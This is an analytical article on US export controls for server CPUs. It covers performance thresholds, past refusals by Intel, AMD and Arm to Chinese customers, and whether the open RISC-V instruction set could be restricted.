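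Those Xeons were widely used, and newer ones have higher TPP. The Xeon 6980P, on sale since September 2024, has 128 cores with the same matrix throughput per core. At its all-core boost of 3.2 GHz, its TPP is 6,711, well above the 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies regardless of density. At its base speed of 2.0 GHz, its TPP is 4,194, which places it in 3A090.b. The choice of clock speed therefore no longer determines whether the processor is controlled, only how strictly. A 192-core chip with these matrix units would pass 4,800 at just 1.53 GHz. These calculations use published specifications and do not show how Intel or BIS has classified any particular model.

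By contrast, AMD's EPYC 9965, from October 2024, has 192 cores but no matrix units. Its vector units, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, can do about 256 8-bit operations per core per cycle, an eighth of the Xeon's rate. Even at its maximum clock of 3.7 GHz, its TPP is 1,455, below every threshold. AMD has announced up to 256 cores for its successor, Venice. At the same rate per core, Venice would need to run all 256 at almost 4.6 GHz to reach a TPP of 2,400.

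CSET expected the share of CPUs above the thresholds to grow as chipmakers improved the processors' matrix arithmetic. That is happening at Intel, but a buyer who wants as many cores as possible can still choose a CPU far below the thresholds.

### What a controlled CPU's seller has to do

Most of the Xeons on CSET's list were eligible for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that BIS created in October 2023. An exporter to China notifies BIS instead of applying for a licence, then waits up to 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that BIS added a companion exception in April 2024, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which covers certain other destinations and doesn't require notification.

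Under the February 2025 text, a data-centre chip qualifies for these exceptions only if it falls under 3A090.b. The 64-core Xeon at its all-core boost is therefore eligible, but the 128-core model is not.

NAC is probably still in force after the November 2026 rule, which rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule also removed a number of licence exceptions, but NAC is older than the scheme. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) described the scheme as revising NAC and ACA and creating three further exceptions. Rescinding it should therefore undo the revisions and leave the original NAC in place. This is inferred from the history of the rules, and a seller would need to check the exception's current conditions.

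A CPU that does not qualify for an exception needs a licence. The January 2026 rule helps the seller because BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS set these limits to include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X accelerators, and every mainstream server CPU is far below both limits. The rule did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

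The conditions could still cause problems for a CPU maker. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The applicant must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, which is difficult in a year when server CPUs are scarce. The concession covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. According to BIS's summary, the concession is also limited to products that were on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which would exclude CPUs launched later in 2026.

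### Export versions without matrix units

Intel could avoid the controls by selling China a Xeon with the matrix units turned off. The 64-core chip would then rely on its vector units, and its TPP at the all-core boost would fall from 3,041 to 380. The 128-core chip's TPP would fall to 839. Capping the 64-core chip's clock at 2.2 GHz would also bring it below the threshold, with a TPP of 2,307, but would slow everything it does.

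CSET expects American designers to take the first route quickly, and there are precedents. Intel disabled a vector extension on its 2021 Alder Lake desktop processors, at first through microcode, the chip's internal software, and later by physically cutting the circuits off. It has also made slower versions of its Gaudi accelerators for China.

A buyer who wants the CPU to direct accelerators would lose almost nothing without AMX, because launching kernels, splitting text into tokens, compiling code and querying databases don't use it. The customers affected would be those who run AI models on the CPU itself. According to CSET, Alibaba Cloud has advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for serving models, and the South Korean company Naver is replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications.

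Those uses are the best argument for keeping CPUs under 3A090. CSET reasons that if Chinese companies serve AI models on imported CPUs, they can save their scarce accelerators for developing new models. But CSET also warns that controls on even a few top CPUs could make Chinese customers fear wider restrictions and turn to domestic designers. China supplied 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023, across all products and not only server chips. Two of the CSET writers also advise a law firm on semiconductor policy. The strength of the argument for control depends on how well a CPU with a high TPP runs a model.

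### Arithmetic is a poor guide to usefulness

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made a less powerful accelerator for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The 64-core Xeon has a higher TPP, 3,041, but its eight memory channels supply about 358 GB per second, compared with the H20's 4,000.

This difference matters when a chatbot writes an answer, because the chip reads all of a dense model's weights for each token. A model with 14 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 28 GB, so for a single user, memory bandwidth limits the Xeon to about 13 tokens per second and the H20 to about 143. The Xeon is eleven times slower at this task despite its higher TPP. It does better when processing a long prompt, where arithmetic matters more, so its high TPP has some meaning.

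The US government came to see the H20 as a problem despite its TPP. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. A limit on TPP, which measures only arithmetic, therefore becomes a weaker guide to how fast a chip can serve a model. They also estimate that the recent relaxation of US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled GPUs from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

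The problem is greater for a host CPU, because TPP does not even approximately measure its work. A server might use an EPYC 9965, with a TPP of 1,455, to feed eight accelerators and run tools for hundreds of agents. Replacing it with the 128-core Xeon would raise the TPP to 6,711 but leave a third fewer cores for the tools. The EPYC, which is not controlled, may well be the better processor for this job.

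### Haas's case against a threshold

In the June 2026 interview that The Standard carried, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, argued that a ban on AI CPUs would be nearly impossible because CPUs are used everywhere and the ones that help AI are hard to tell from the rest. He contrasted them with Nvidia's GPUs, for which regulators can set specific limits on performance and memory bandwidth. He conceded that Washington could try to impose a ban.

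Regulators can set a threshold for CPUs. 3A090 already separates Xeons with matrix units from EPYCs without them, and the United States controlled general-purpose computers by their speed long before the AI boom. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed the measure of speed from millions of theoretical operations per second to weighted teraflops, following an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. The limits were hard to keep useful because ordinary business machines kept reaching them, so Washington raised them several times around 2000.

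Haas has a stronger argument about what a threshold would achieve. The existing threshold identifies CPUs that are good at matrix arithmetic, but the host CPU in an AI server does not need to be. Arm has a large stake in the question. In May it doubled its forecast of demand for its own server CPU to $2 billion over its 2027 and 2028 financial years, and it expects about $15 billion a year within roughly five years. But the argument can be checked by using the specifications of other companies' chips to see which servers a different threshold would catch.

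**Memory bandwidth.** The January 2026 rule already defines this as the total bandwidth to all of a chip's memory, whether in the same package or outside it. Its limit of 6,500 GB per second is 18 times the 64-core Xeon's bandwidth, so BIS would have to set a much lower limit for CPUs. A limit of 1,000 GB per second would exempt today's EPYCs, at about 600, but cover Nvidia's Vera, at 1,200, and AMD's Venice, for which the company has announced 1,600. Venice is AMD's next mainstream server line, which businesses will buy for databases and engineering simulations as well as AI. The restriction would do little to hold back AI agents, since Adiletta and colleagues found that doubling the memory speed changed the running time of the agents' tools by about 1 per cent or less.

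**Accelerator links.** BIS used to test chips against a limit of 600 GB per second for their external connections. National Law Review (2023) reported that BIS dropped this test from 3A090 in October 2023. The test would catch many ordinary servers if it were applied to CPUs. Counting both directions, the 64-core Xeon's 80 PCIe 5.0 lanes carry 640 GB per second, and the EPYC 9965's 128 lanes carry 1,024. Operators also use these lanes for drives and network cards, so a storage server with no accelerator would exceed the limit.

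BIS could instead restrict only CPUs with a direct link to a GPU, such as Nvidia's NVLink-C2C. Of these tests, this one would affect the fewest ordinary servers, because it would cover Nvidia's Grace and Vera but almost no x86 processors. But Chinese operators could still attach accelerators to an x86 host over PCIe, as most of the industry does. They would lose some speed when the GPU has to read from the CPU's memory, but little otherwise. Nvidia could also sell a CPU with the link disabled or slowed, much as it slowed the links between GPUs in the A800.

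**Core count** is the measure closest to what agents need. A limit of 64 cores would catch the large processors that cloud companies divide among many customers, most of whom run websites and business software. It would also be the easiest limit to get around, because two 32-core chips can run as many tools as one 64-core chip, for somewhat more money, power and space. Cores also vary in performance. Intel's Xeon 6+ line offers up to 288 small cores, each much weaker than one of the 128 in the 6980P.

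A licence requirement could depend on intended use, applying only when the seller knows that the CPUs are for AI. This would exempt a bank's database server, even if it contained the same processor as an AI cluster. The rule would work best for complete systems, and entry 4A090 already covers servers that contain controlled accelerators, including their CPUs. It would work badly for CPUs that a cloud company buys in bulk, because the company can use them for web hosting one day and to run AI agents' tools the next.

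The November 2026 rule has a test of this kind for data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies once those companies receive more than a total of 12 million TPP of computing, and it covers only items in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries. BIS could extend the list to ordinary CPUs, but it would need a different unit, because about 760 H200 accelerators reach 12 million TPP, while it would take more than 8,200 EPYC 9965s, with almost 1.6 million cores between them, to do the same.

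## Controls on x86 and Arm processors

Performance thresholds miss most server CPUs, but every x86 or Arm processor depends on designs that a few companies own, and a government can order those companies to refuse a particular customer. The United States has done so several times since 2015, mostly through the Entity List. The results have varied with what the supplier withheld and how much it had already handed over.

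### Four things an owner can refuse

| What the owner refuses | What stops | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | New servers and spare parts | Every chip already delivered |
| A licence for a core design | New chips that use that core | Older cores it has licensed, and chips built with them |
| An architecture licence, the right to design one's own compatible cores | Lawful work on new compatible cores | The core designs its engineers have finished, unless the contract ends those rights too |
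| Updates and support | Engineering help, private bug fixes and later versions | The last version it received |

Denying a customer finished chips stops shipments at once, and an expanding cloud company notices as soon as its stocks run out. Its existing servers keep working because their processors need no permission from Intel or AMD to run. Almost all x86 customers are exposed only to a cutoff of finished chips, since they buy chips rather than designs.

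Denying a customer a core design takes years to have its full effect. Arm said in its annual report for the year to March 2025 that its products generally take five or more years to go from initial design to new end-user applications. A customer that loses access to Arm's newest core can therefore keep launching chips with the previous one for some time. Arm has no practical way to recall design files that the customer has already copied.

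An architecture licence gives its holder more independence, but Arm can attach conditions that apply after the licence ends. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) describes a dispute over such a condition. In March 2022 Arm terminated the architecture licence of Nuvia, a chip start-up that Qualcomm had bought. It then sued both companies in Delaware to make them stop using the technology Nuvia had developed under the licence and destroy it. A jury decided in December 2024 that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence, but it could not agree on whether Nuvia had. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Nuvia had not breached the licence either, and Arm appealed. Qualcomm had its own Arm licence, which many firms would not have, but the case suggests how hard it would be to get a Chinese court to make a Chinese company destroy its designs.

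Losing support does the least immediate damage. It most affects engineers who are partway through designing a chip and need its owner's help to adapt a licensed core to a new manufacturing process. Operators of finished servers are less affected because they can often get security fixes from public sources, such as the many microcode updates Intel posts online.

### Intel and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer

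Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013. It had 32,000 Xeon CPUs and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, all made by Intel. The National University of Defense Technology, which developed the machine, planned to roughly double its peak speed in 2015 with newer Intel parts.

Intel said the Commerce Department told it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 BIS added the university that had built the Tianhe supercomputers, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, to the Entity List. BIS explained in its notice that the university had used American processors in the Tianhe machines, which it believed supported nuclear explosive activities. Supplying the four organisations with anything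 subject to the EAR now required a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phi. The upgraded machine first appeared on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2018, with a measured speed of 61.4 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), up from 33.9. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by about three years. But the university replaced only the accelerators, and the upgraded Tianhe-2 still used the same model of Intel Xeon for its host processors.

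China's second project did not depend on Intel. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi that used only Chinese-designed processors, took first place on the TOP500 with 93 petaflops. The American refusal did not start such projects, although commentators often present TaihuLight as a response to it. The Sunway line of processors was about a decade old by then, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer had run on them in 2011. The refusal may have helped such projects win funding.

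### AMD's joint venture and the listing of its partners

In April 2016 AMD announced that it would license processor technology to a joint venture with a Chinese investment company, THATIC, for $293 million plus royalties. The venture would make x86 server chips for the Chinese market. AMD had lost $660 million in 2015 and needed the money.

AMD and THATIC set up two companies. AMD owned 51 per cent of the first, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, which held the licensed technology and arranged manufacture. THATIC owned 70 per cent of the second, Hygon, which designed and sold the chips. The usual explanation for this structure is that AMD could share the x86 rights it licenses from Intel only with a company it controlled.

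Hygon's first processor, Dhyana, went into production in 2018. It was so similar to AMD's first EPYC server chip that Linux developers could support it largely by adding the new manufacturer's name to the operating system and reusing AMD's code. The main differences included support for Chinese encryption standards. This transferred much more technology than selling a chip would have, because Chinese engineers now had a modern x86 core design to study and change.

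In June 2019, BIS listed both companies and Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker with a large stake in Hygon. BIS said Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its machines. Any further export to the venture now required a licence. AMD stopped its technical work with the companies. A few weeks earlier, it had said that its own licence to the venture covered a single generation of technology and that it planned no more transfers. The Congressional Research Service counts Hygon and Sugon among the Chinese firms that the first Trump administration listed in its campaign against China's chip industry.

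The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Pentagon officials had tried to stop the deal from the start. AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies starting in 2015, that none had objected, and that the technology performed worse than other processors on the market. The listing came three years after the deal and a year after Dhyana went into production.

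The listing allowed Hygon to keep designs it had received lawfully, and its engineers could continue working on them. By the time the company went public in Shanghai in 2022, it had released later generations of its processors. The United States then targeted manufacturing. In October 2022, BIS brought Hygon and Sugon under a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends to foundries abroad.

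### Huawei loses Arm's support, then Intel's licences

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019. Within days, according to a memo obtained by the BBC, Arm told its staff to halt active contracts, support and pending work with Huawei and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon. Arm is British, but it said in the memo that its designs contained US-origin technology, which can bring foreign products within US jurisdiction.

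The loss of support threatened Huawei's later chips, but the company already had what it needed for its current products. It held an architecture licence for Armv8, the version of the instruction set then in use, and in January 2019 it had announced the Kunpeng 920, a 64-core server CPU with cores of its own design.

Arm's refusal to support HiSilicon lasted only a few months. In October 2019 Arm told Reuters that a legal review had found Armv8 and its successor to be of UK origin, so it could continue to support HiSilicon. An American order to a foreign owner of an instruction set may therefore fail if the owner can show that too little of its technology is American.

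The US government achieved much more by cutting Huawei off from its foundry. In May 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC, which made the Kunpeng 920, stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei still had the core design and the right to use the instruction set, but it could no longer have its chips made at the most advanced plants.

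Huawei also bought x86 processors. Because of the listing, Intel needed licences to supply it, and received some for laptop processors in 2020. Huawei had less success getting Intel chips for its servers, and in 2021 it sold its x86 server business, xFusion, to a buyer backed by the government of Henan province. xFusion was not on the Entity List and continued to sell servers with Intel processors.

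The laptop licences ended in May 2024, a few weeks after Huawei released a laptop with one of Intel's newest processors and members of Congress complained. Intel told investors that the Commerce Department had immediately revoked licences to export "consumer-related items" to a customer in China, and that it expected quarterly revenue to be below the midpoint of its forecast. Intel's statement concerned consumer products, not servers, although the episode is often cited as a control on Huawei's AI.

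BIS needed no new rule to revoke its permission, because the Entity List requirement was already in place. Huawei could use the processors it had already received but could not order more. A year later it was selling laptops with its own Arm-based processor, the Kirin X90.

### Arm's most powerful cores and Alibaba

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs server CPUs around cores that it licenses from Arm. Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022) summarises a December 2022 Financial Times report that Alibaba could not buy Arm's most powerful designs, the Neoverse V1 and V2. Arm did not offer them because it had concluded that the United States and Britain would not license cores with such high performance, although neither government had refused a licence.

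The newspaper's sources connected the restriction to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* describes the arrangement as an agreement among 42 nations to control technology with both civil and military uses. The members agree on a common list, but each decides on licences under its own law. A design that Arm exports from Britain can therefore need a British licence even if it contains no American technology. The argument that allowed Arm to support Huawei in 2019 would not have helped it sell Neoverse V cores to Alibaba.

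Neither summary names the entry on the list, but 3.E.2 fits well. It covers technology for developing or producing a processor core that meets any of several tests. A core meets one of them if it can produce more than four results per clock cycle in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is common in scientific computing. Arm's N2, a less powerful core that remained on sale to China, has two 128-bit vector units. Each handles two 64-bit numbers at once, so the core produces four results per cycle, which is at the limit. The V1 has two 256-bit units and the V2 has four 128-bit units, so each produces eight. These figures count a combined multiply and add as one result.

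In its report for the year to March 2025, Arm told investors that its Neoverse V processors met or exceeded both American and British performance thresholds and needed licences from both countries for delivery to China. It described these licences as "challenging and unpredictable" to obtain. Arm repeated in its 2026 annual report that licences for some processors can be difficult to get.

Alibaba had a substitute from the same supplier. Its Yitian 710 server CPU uses an N-series design, according to *Arm的智能体时代答卷* (陶, 2026), an account of Arm's annual conference in China. Arm told investors that it had met Chinese demand by licensing cores below the thresholds, and that the lost sales had not materially affected its business. The N series may even suit a cloud company better, because Arm designed it to fit more cores into the same area and use less energy, whereas it designed the V series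 to make each core faster.

The restriction may also have loosened. According to 陶, Arm vice-president Eddie Ramirez said in September 2026 that a Chinese partner had adopted a V-series compute subsystem, which packages cores with the circuits that connect them. This is hard to reconcile with Arm's filings. Arm may have obtained a licence or changed the design to stay below the limits, but Ramirez did not explain.

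Most of Arm's Chinese business goes through Arm China, which has exclusive rights to sublicense certain Arm designs in China. Arm has only an indirect stake of about 4.8 per cent in Arm China and no management rights. The British or American government can prevent Arm from sending new designs to Arm China, but Arm has little control over what that company does once it has them.

### Arm's own chip for ByteDance

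In March 2026 Arm began offering a finished server processor, the AGI CPU, alongside its licences. On 2 June Haas named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a customer. Arm gave no volumes, commercial terms or deployment details, according to Invezz's *Arm names ByteDance and Oracle as users* (2026), so the chips could have been for ByteDance's data centres outside China.

Arm was more specific in September, when it announced that Lenovo and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, would deploy the processor in the Chinese market, according to Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户* (2026). Arm gave no timetable. Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) called them the chip's first Chinese customers, despite the June announcement. Volcano Engine will use the chip for sandboxes, isolated environments in which AI agents can run code without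 endangering other systems. Caixin reported that the first of these sandboxes were already on the market, while TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) described them as planned. Either way, at least some of the chips are for use in China, for the AI agent work that has driven the recent demand for CPUs.

According to 陶, Ramirez said that Arm could deliver the AGI CPU to China, had designed the chip with this in mind and complied fully with the rules. This leaves open whether Arm obtained a licence for the sale or did not need one.

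The Arm processor's specifications suggest that it needs no licence under entry 3A090. Arm lists up to 136 cores and a maximum clock speed of 3.7 gigahertz. Each core can do about 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, the same as AMD's EPYC. This gives 129 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 1,030, well below the lowest threshold of 1,600. A licence could still be necessary if the buyer were on the Entity List or if Arm knew of a military use.

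The chip's cores are Neoverse V3s, from the same series as the designs that Arm withheld from Alibaba. The two cases differ because entry 3.E.2 controls the technology for making a core, which a customer who buys a finished chip does not receive. ByteDance can run programs on a V3, but it cannot alter the core, combine it with its own circuits or take the design to another foundry.

Selling finished chips leaves the design's owner with more leverage than licensing would. If Washington or London later ordered Arm to stop selling them, ByteDance would keep its installed processors but could not expand, and it would have no design to continue from. ByteDance already has reason to worry about supply, since Caixin reports that by July Arm had secured enough manufacturing capacity for $1 billion of sales over two financial years, half the demand it forecast. ByteDance is also developing its own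 CPU and is targeting early 2027. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that the American company Qualcomm is helping to speed up development and secure foundry capacity.

### How much is a delay worth?

Governments can order the companies that own the x86 and Arm designs to restrict supply, and those companies have generally complied. Arm even withheld its V-series cores before anyone had refused it a licence. But such orders only affect future transfers. Tianhe-2 kept its Xeon processors, Hygon kept AMD's core design and Huawei kept its Armv8 cores. Controls on a proprietary design are therefore strongest before the first transfer, when the government often has the least reason to object to the customer.

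CPU designers almost always depend on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V cores. If BIS continues to control AI-capable CPUs, CSET recommends that it also check whether its rules cover licences for instruction sets and core designs, and consider controlling any licences they do not cover. Otherwise, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled CPU might license an instruction set or core design and use it to design its own.

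Supporters of refusals can argue that delay is worthwhile even if designs stay in use. Tianhe-2 got its upgrade about three years late. Hygon received AMD's first Zen core but none of the four main generations that AMD released between 2019 and 2024, and had to make its own improvements. Because development takes five years or more, a company that loses a supplier cannot quickly catch up by spending more. AI models improve within months, so a lead of even two or three years could cover the period that matters most to American officials.

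This argument holds when the customer has nothing comparable to use in the meantime. Tianhe-2's owners had no ready replacement for the Xeon Phi. Alibaba could license the N series, and a cloud company that is not on the Entity List can choose among Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Arm. If one supplier refuses an order, the main effect is to move it to another. The Entity List avoids this problem because it binds every supplier subject to US rules, but it covers only the organisations it names.

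Delay also matters less for a host CPU than for an accelerator. An operator with older CPUs can often compensate by installing more of them, as long as it can still buy them. Huawei's loss of TSMC, by contrast, affected every advanced chip it designed, including its AI accelerators. Each refusal also gives the customer a reason to protect itself against the next one. The United States had no Intel licence left to revoke once Huawei sold laptops with its own processor.

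## Whether law can restrict an open instruction set

American orders worked on Intel, AMD and Arm because each company had something to withhold. RISC-V has no owner that could withhold it, so a Chinese company can build a RISC-V processor without asking anyone for a licence. A restriction would therefore have to stop people from sharing knowledge, much of which is already on public websites. Since 2023, members of Congress have urged BIS to attempt such a restriction.

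### What is open, and who decides what goes in

RISC-V International publishes the specification under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text. The organisation also owns the RISC-V trademark, so it could stop a company from using the name but not from using the instructions.

Calista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, described RISC-V as "a standard, not open source". She compared it to Ethernet, which defines how two machines connect but not the machines themselves. Some designers also publish their cores, but most of the work of turning the specification into a finished server chip stays private.

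New instructions are usually added as extensions. Members who want one propose a task group, and a technical steering committee approves its charter. The group drafts the text, normally in a public online repository, and tests it in compilers and emulators. Once the design settles, the group freezes it and opens a public review, usually of at least 30 days, in which outsiders can also comment. The steering committee and then the board vote on whether to ratify it. A ratified extension stays fixed so that existing programs keep working, and later additions go into a new extension. The vector extension went through several years of drafts before it was ratified in late 2021.

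Companies, universities and individuals can join, and membership is free for individuals. According to Redmond, members and contributions are spread equally across the Americas, Europe and Asia. The board is balanced differently because companies can get seats by paying for the highest class of membership. In a September 2025 letter to BIS, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025) said that Chinese firms made up nearly half of the board. They included Huawei and the CPU designer Phytium, both on the Entity List. Board members can vote on ratification, but their seats do not give them access to other members' circuits.

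### The move to Switzerland

The organisation began in 2015 as the RISC-V Foundation, an American nonprofit. In November 2019, six months after BIS listed Huawei, it announced that it would leave the United States, and it completed the move in March 2020. CSET attributes the decision partly to a wish to insulate the group from geopolitics. CSIS says, more specifically, that the group wanted to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. Redmond told Reuters in 2019 that members abroad had said they would be more comfortable if the body were not incorporated in the United States.

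CSET and CSIS both conclude that BIS cannot restrict the publication of the standard or choose who takes part, because the organisation operates outside the United States. The move to Switzerland does make it harder for the US government to order the group to expel a member, but it protects American participants less, because they remain subject to US law. The EAR also apply to US-origin technology wherever it is, so sending a company's secret core design through Zurich does not exempt it. American contributions to the standard are free of export controls mainly because they are public or soon will be, which would also be true if the group had stayed in the United States.

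### The House committee's argument

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) argued for restriction in a November letter to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. Eighteen members of Congress, from both houses, signed it. They wanted the Commerce Department to use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require US persons to get a licence before engaging with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They said this would show the government what Americans were sharing and stop them from transferring expertise without approval.

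Their case depends on four claims: China gains from American contributions, the gain helps it escape export controls, a licence requirement would deny it that gain, and the harm to the United States would be smaller than the benefit.

The lawmakers wrote that much of the work on RISC-V "is said to involve U.S. semiconductor engineering talent" and that membership gave Chinese firms access to this expertise. They gave no example of a design that had passed from an American member to a Chinese one. CSIS responds that standard-setting does not require firms to share confidential information, which they use only when they build their own processors. That is a good answer about circuit designs, but engineers also learn from discussion, such as why a group rejected an option or which instruction turned out to be slow in hardware. Chinese designers benefit from this, as Americans benefit from listening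 to Alibaba's engineers.

The committee also cited China's share of RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, which was about half. TechHQ's *Here’s why restricting China from RISC-V tech would hurt the US* put total shipments at more than 10 billion. The world buys only tens of millions of server CPUs a year, so nearly all of those chips must be small controllers inside other products, and China's share of them is poor evidence about servers.

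The lawmakers argued that RISC-V allows China to develop advanced chips without a US licence. They named Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List that was reportedly working with RISC-V. The committee's announcement, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023), called Western dominance of chip design a "chokepoint". CSET replied that RISC-V did not yet present a threat, because the controls were aimed at AI accelerators, whose makers typically write their own instruction sets. It said RISC-V would become a threat if general-purpose processors became fast enough to need licences.

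Some Xeons now exceed the thresholds, and Arm withheld its Neoverse V cores from Alibaba because of export rules. If Alibaba uses RISC-V, it can attempt a core of any speed without permission from Arm or the British or American government. But it still has to design a fast core and find a foundry to make the chip, and the foreign direct product rule can apply to the chip whatever instruction set it uses. Huawei lost more when TSMC stopped making its chips than when Arm briefly stopped its support.

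The argument for a restriction is weakest on whether it would deny China the instruction set, because everything the board has ratified is already public. As a commentator named Wilford told TechHQ, "One can also turn to the internet for the instruction set." CSET and CSIS both expect development to continue without American firms. A restriction could deny China only future American contributions, and only if Americans kept them out of public view.

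The lawmakers proposed that the United States and its allies build their own ecosystem for open collaboration that China could not benefit from. It is hard to see how this would work. Chinese engineers could read any specifications the allies published, and keeping the specifications private would remove much of what attracts start-ups and universities to RISC-V.

The committee acknowledged that open collaboration promised significant benefits to the American industry, but it did not estimate how much of those benefits a licence requirement would eliminate. CSET expects that start-ups would move abroad or incorporate there from the outset, and that larger firms would return to proprietary instruction sets that suit their products less well. CSIS notes that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also have projects that use RISC-V. Jack Kang of SiFive, an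 American company that sells RISC-V core designs and would be among those hurt most, objected in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral that a ban "would be like banning us from working on the internet".

In *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, the commentator kemitchell defended the lawmakers better than they defended themselves. kemitchell assumed that the whole field advances faster when shared technology stays close to the cutting edge, but that the leaders are more secure when it lags behind. On those assumptions, a country should prefer fast progress in calm times but may rationally accept slower progress for a larger lead when it fears war. kemitchell did not necessarily endorse the proposals and found the thinking behind them disturbing, but the reasoning explains why someone who fully understood open standards might still want to restrict one.

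The argument for export controls applies better to core designs than to instruction sets. Intel publishes detailed x86 manuals that Chinese engineers can download. Its advantage over Chinese CPU designers has come from its circuits, factories, legal rights and the software written for x86, not from secrecy about what the instructions do. Slowing development of the RISC-V specification would hold back both American and Chinese users, and there is no obvious reason it would widen the gap between them.

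### How the Commerce Department responded

The department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing potential risks and whether any action within its authority could address them, according to Nellis in *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology*. It warned that it would have to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V, because earlier controls on 5G technology had obstructed US firms in standards bodies with Chinese participants.

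That warning drew on what happened after BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, when American engineers could not be sure whether they were allowed to discuss a technical proposal with Huawei's staff in the room. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which maintains the Ethernet standard, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. CSET recounts that the controls forced US firms out of critical telecoms standards bodies until BIS issued an exemption for standards work, which it later expanded.

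Three months after its reply to Congress, the department expanded the exemption again, which for RISC-V was nearly the opposite of what the committee had asked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) revised the rules for standards work in general. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that certain technology and software released for such work would no longer be subject to the EAR.

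Pressure resumed in 2025, when Warner asked BIS to scrutinise open projects in which Chinese firms hold governance roles and to give American companies guidance on joining them. In October, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) called for export controls on American work that strengthens Chinese RISC-V development, closer review of RISC-V hardware in critical supply chains, and investment in secure alternatives. The last two proposals concern what Americans buy and would not limit Chinese access to the standard.

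No control on RISC-V followed. In a December 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service still listed it among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain open to China. The summary of the November 2026 rule from BIS mentions neither RISC-V nor open standards. *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's vice-president Qi Xiaoning said in July that technology firms around the world were still building a unified ecosystem. If so, the international group has not split either, but Alibaba designs RISC-V processors and would be hurt by a split.

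### What the export rules exclude

Two provisions protect work on RISC-V, and the broader one covers published technology. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026, excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and so is unlimited distribution at a meeting "generally accessible to the interested public".

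The exclusion applies however advanced the technology is. A company that would need a licence to email a fast core design to Shanghai does not need one to post the same files publicly, where people in Shanghai can read them. Few companies would want to, but some universities and research institutes do publish their cores, so the exclusion protects those designs as well as the specification.

A draft that is still inside a working group may not yet count as published, and neither may a conversation about it. The second provision, § 734.10, covers these cases. In the text from BIS, technology released for a "standards-related activity" is not subject to the EAR if it meets one condition about the technology and another about the standard:

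- The technology must be EAR99, or "[c]ontrolled on the CCL for anti-terrorism reasons only", or belong to certain encryption or spacecraft categories. (The CCL is the Commerce Control List.)
- The standard must already be published, or the work must take place "with the intent that the resulting standard will be 'published.'"

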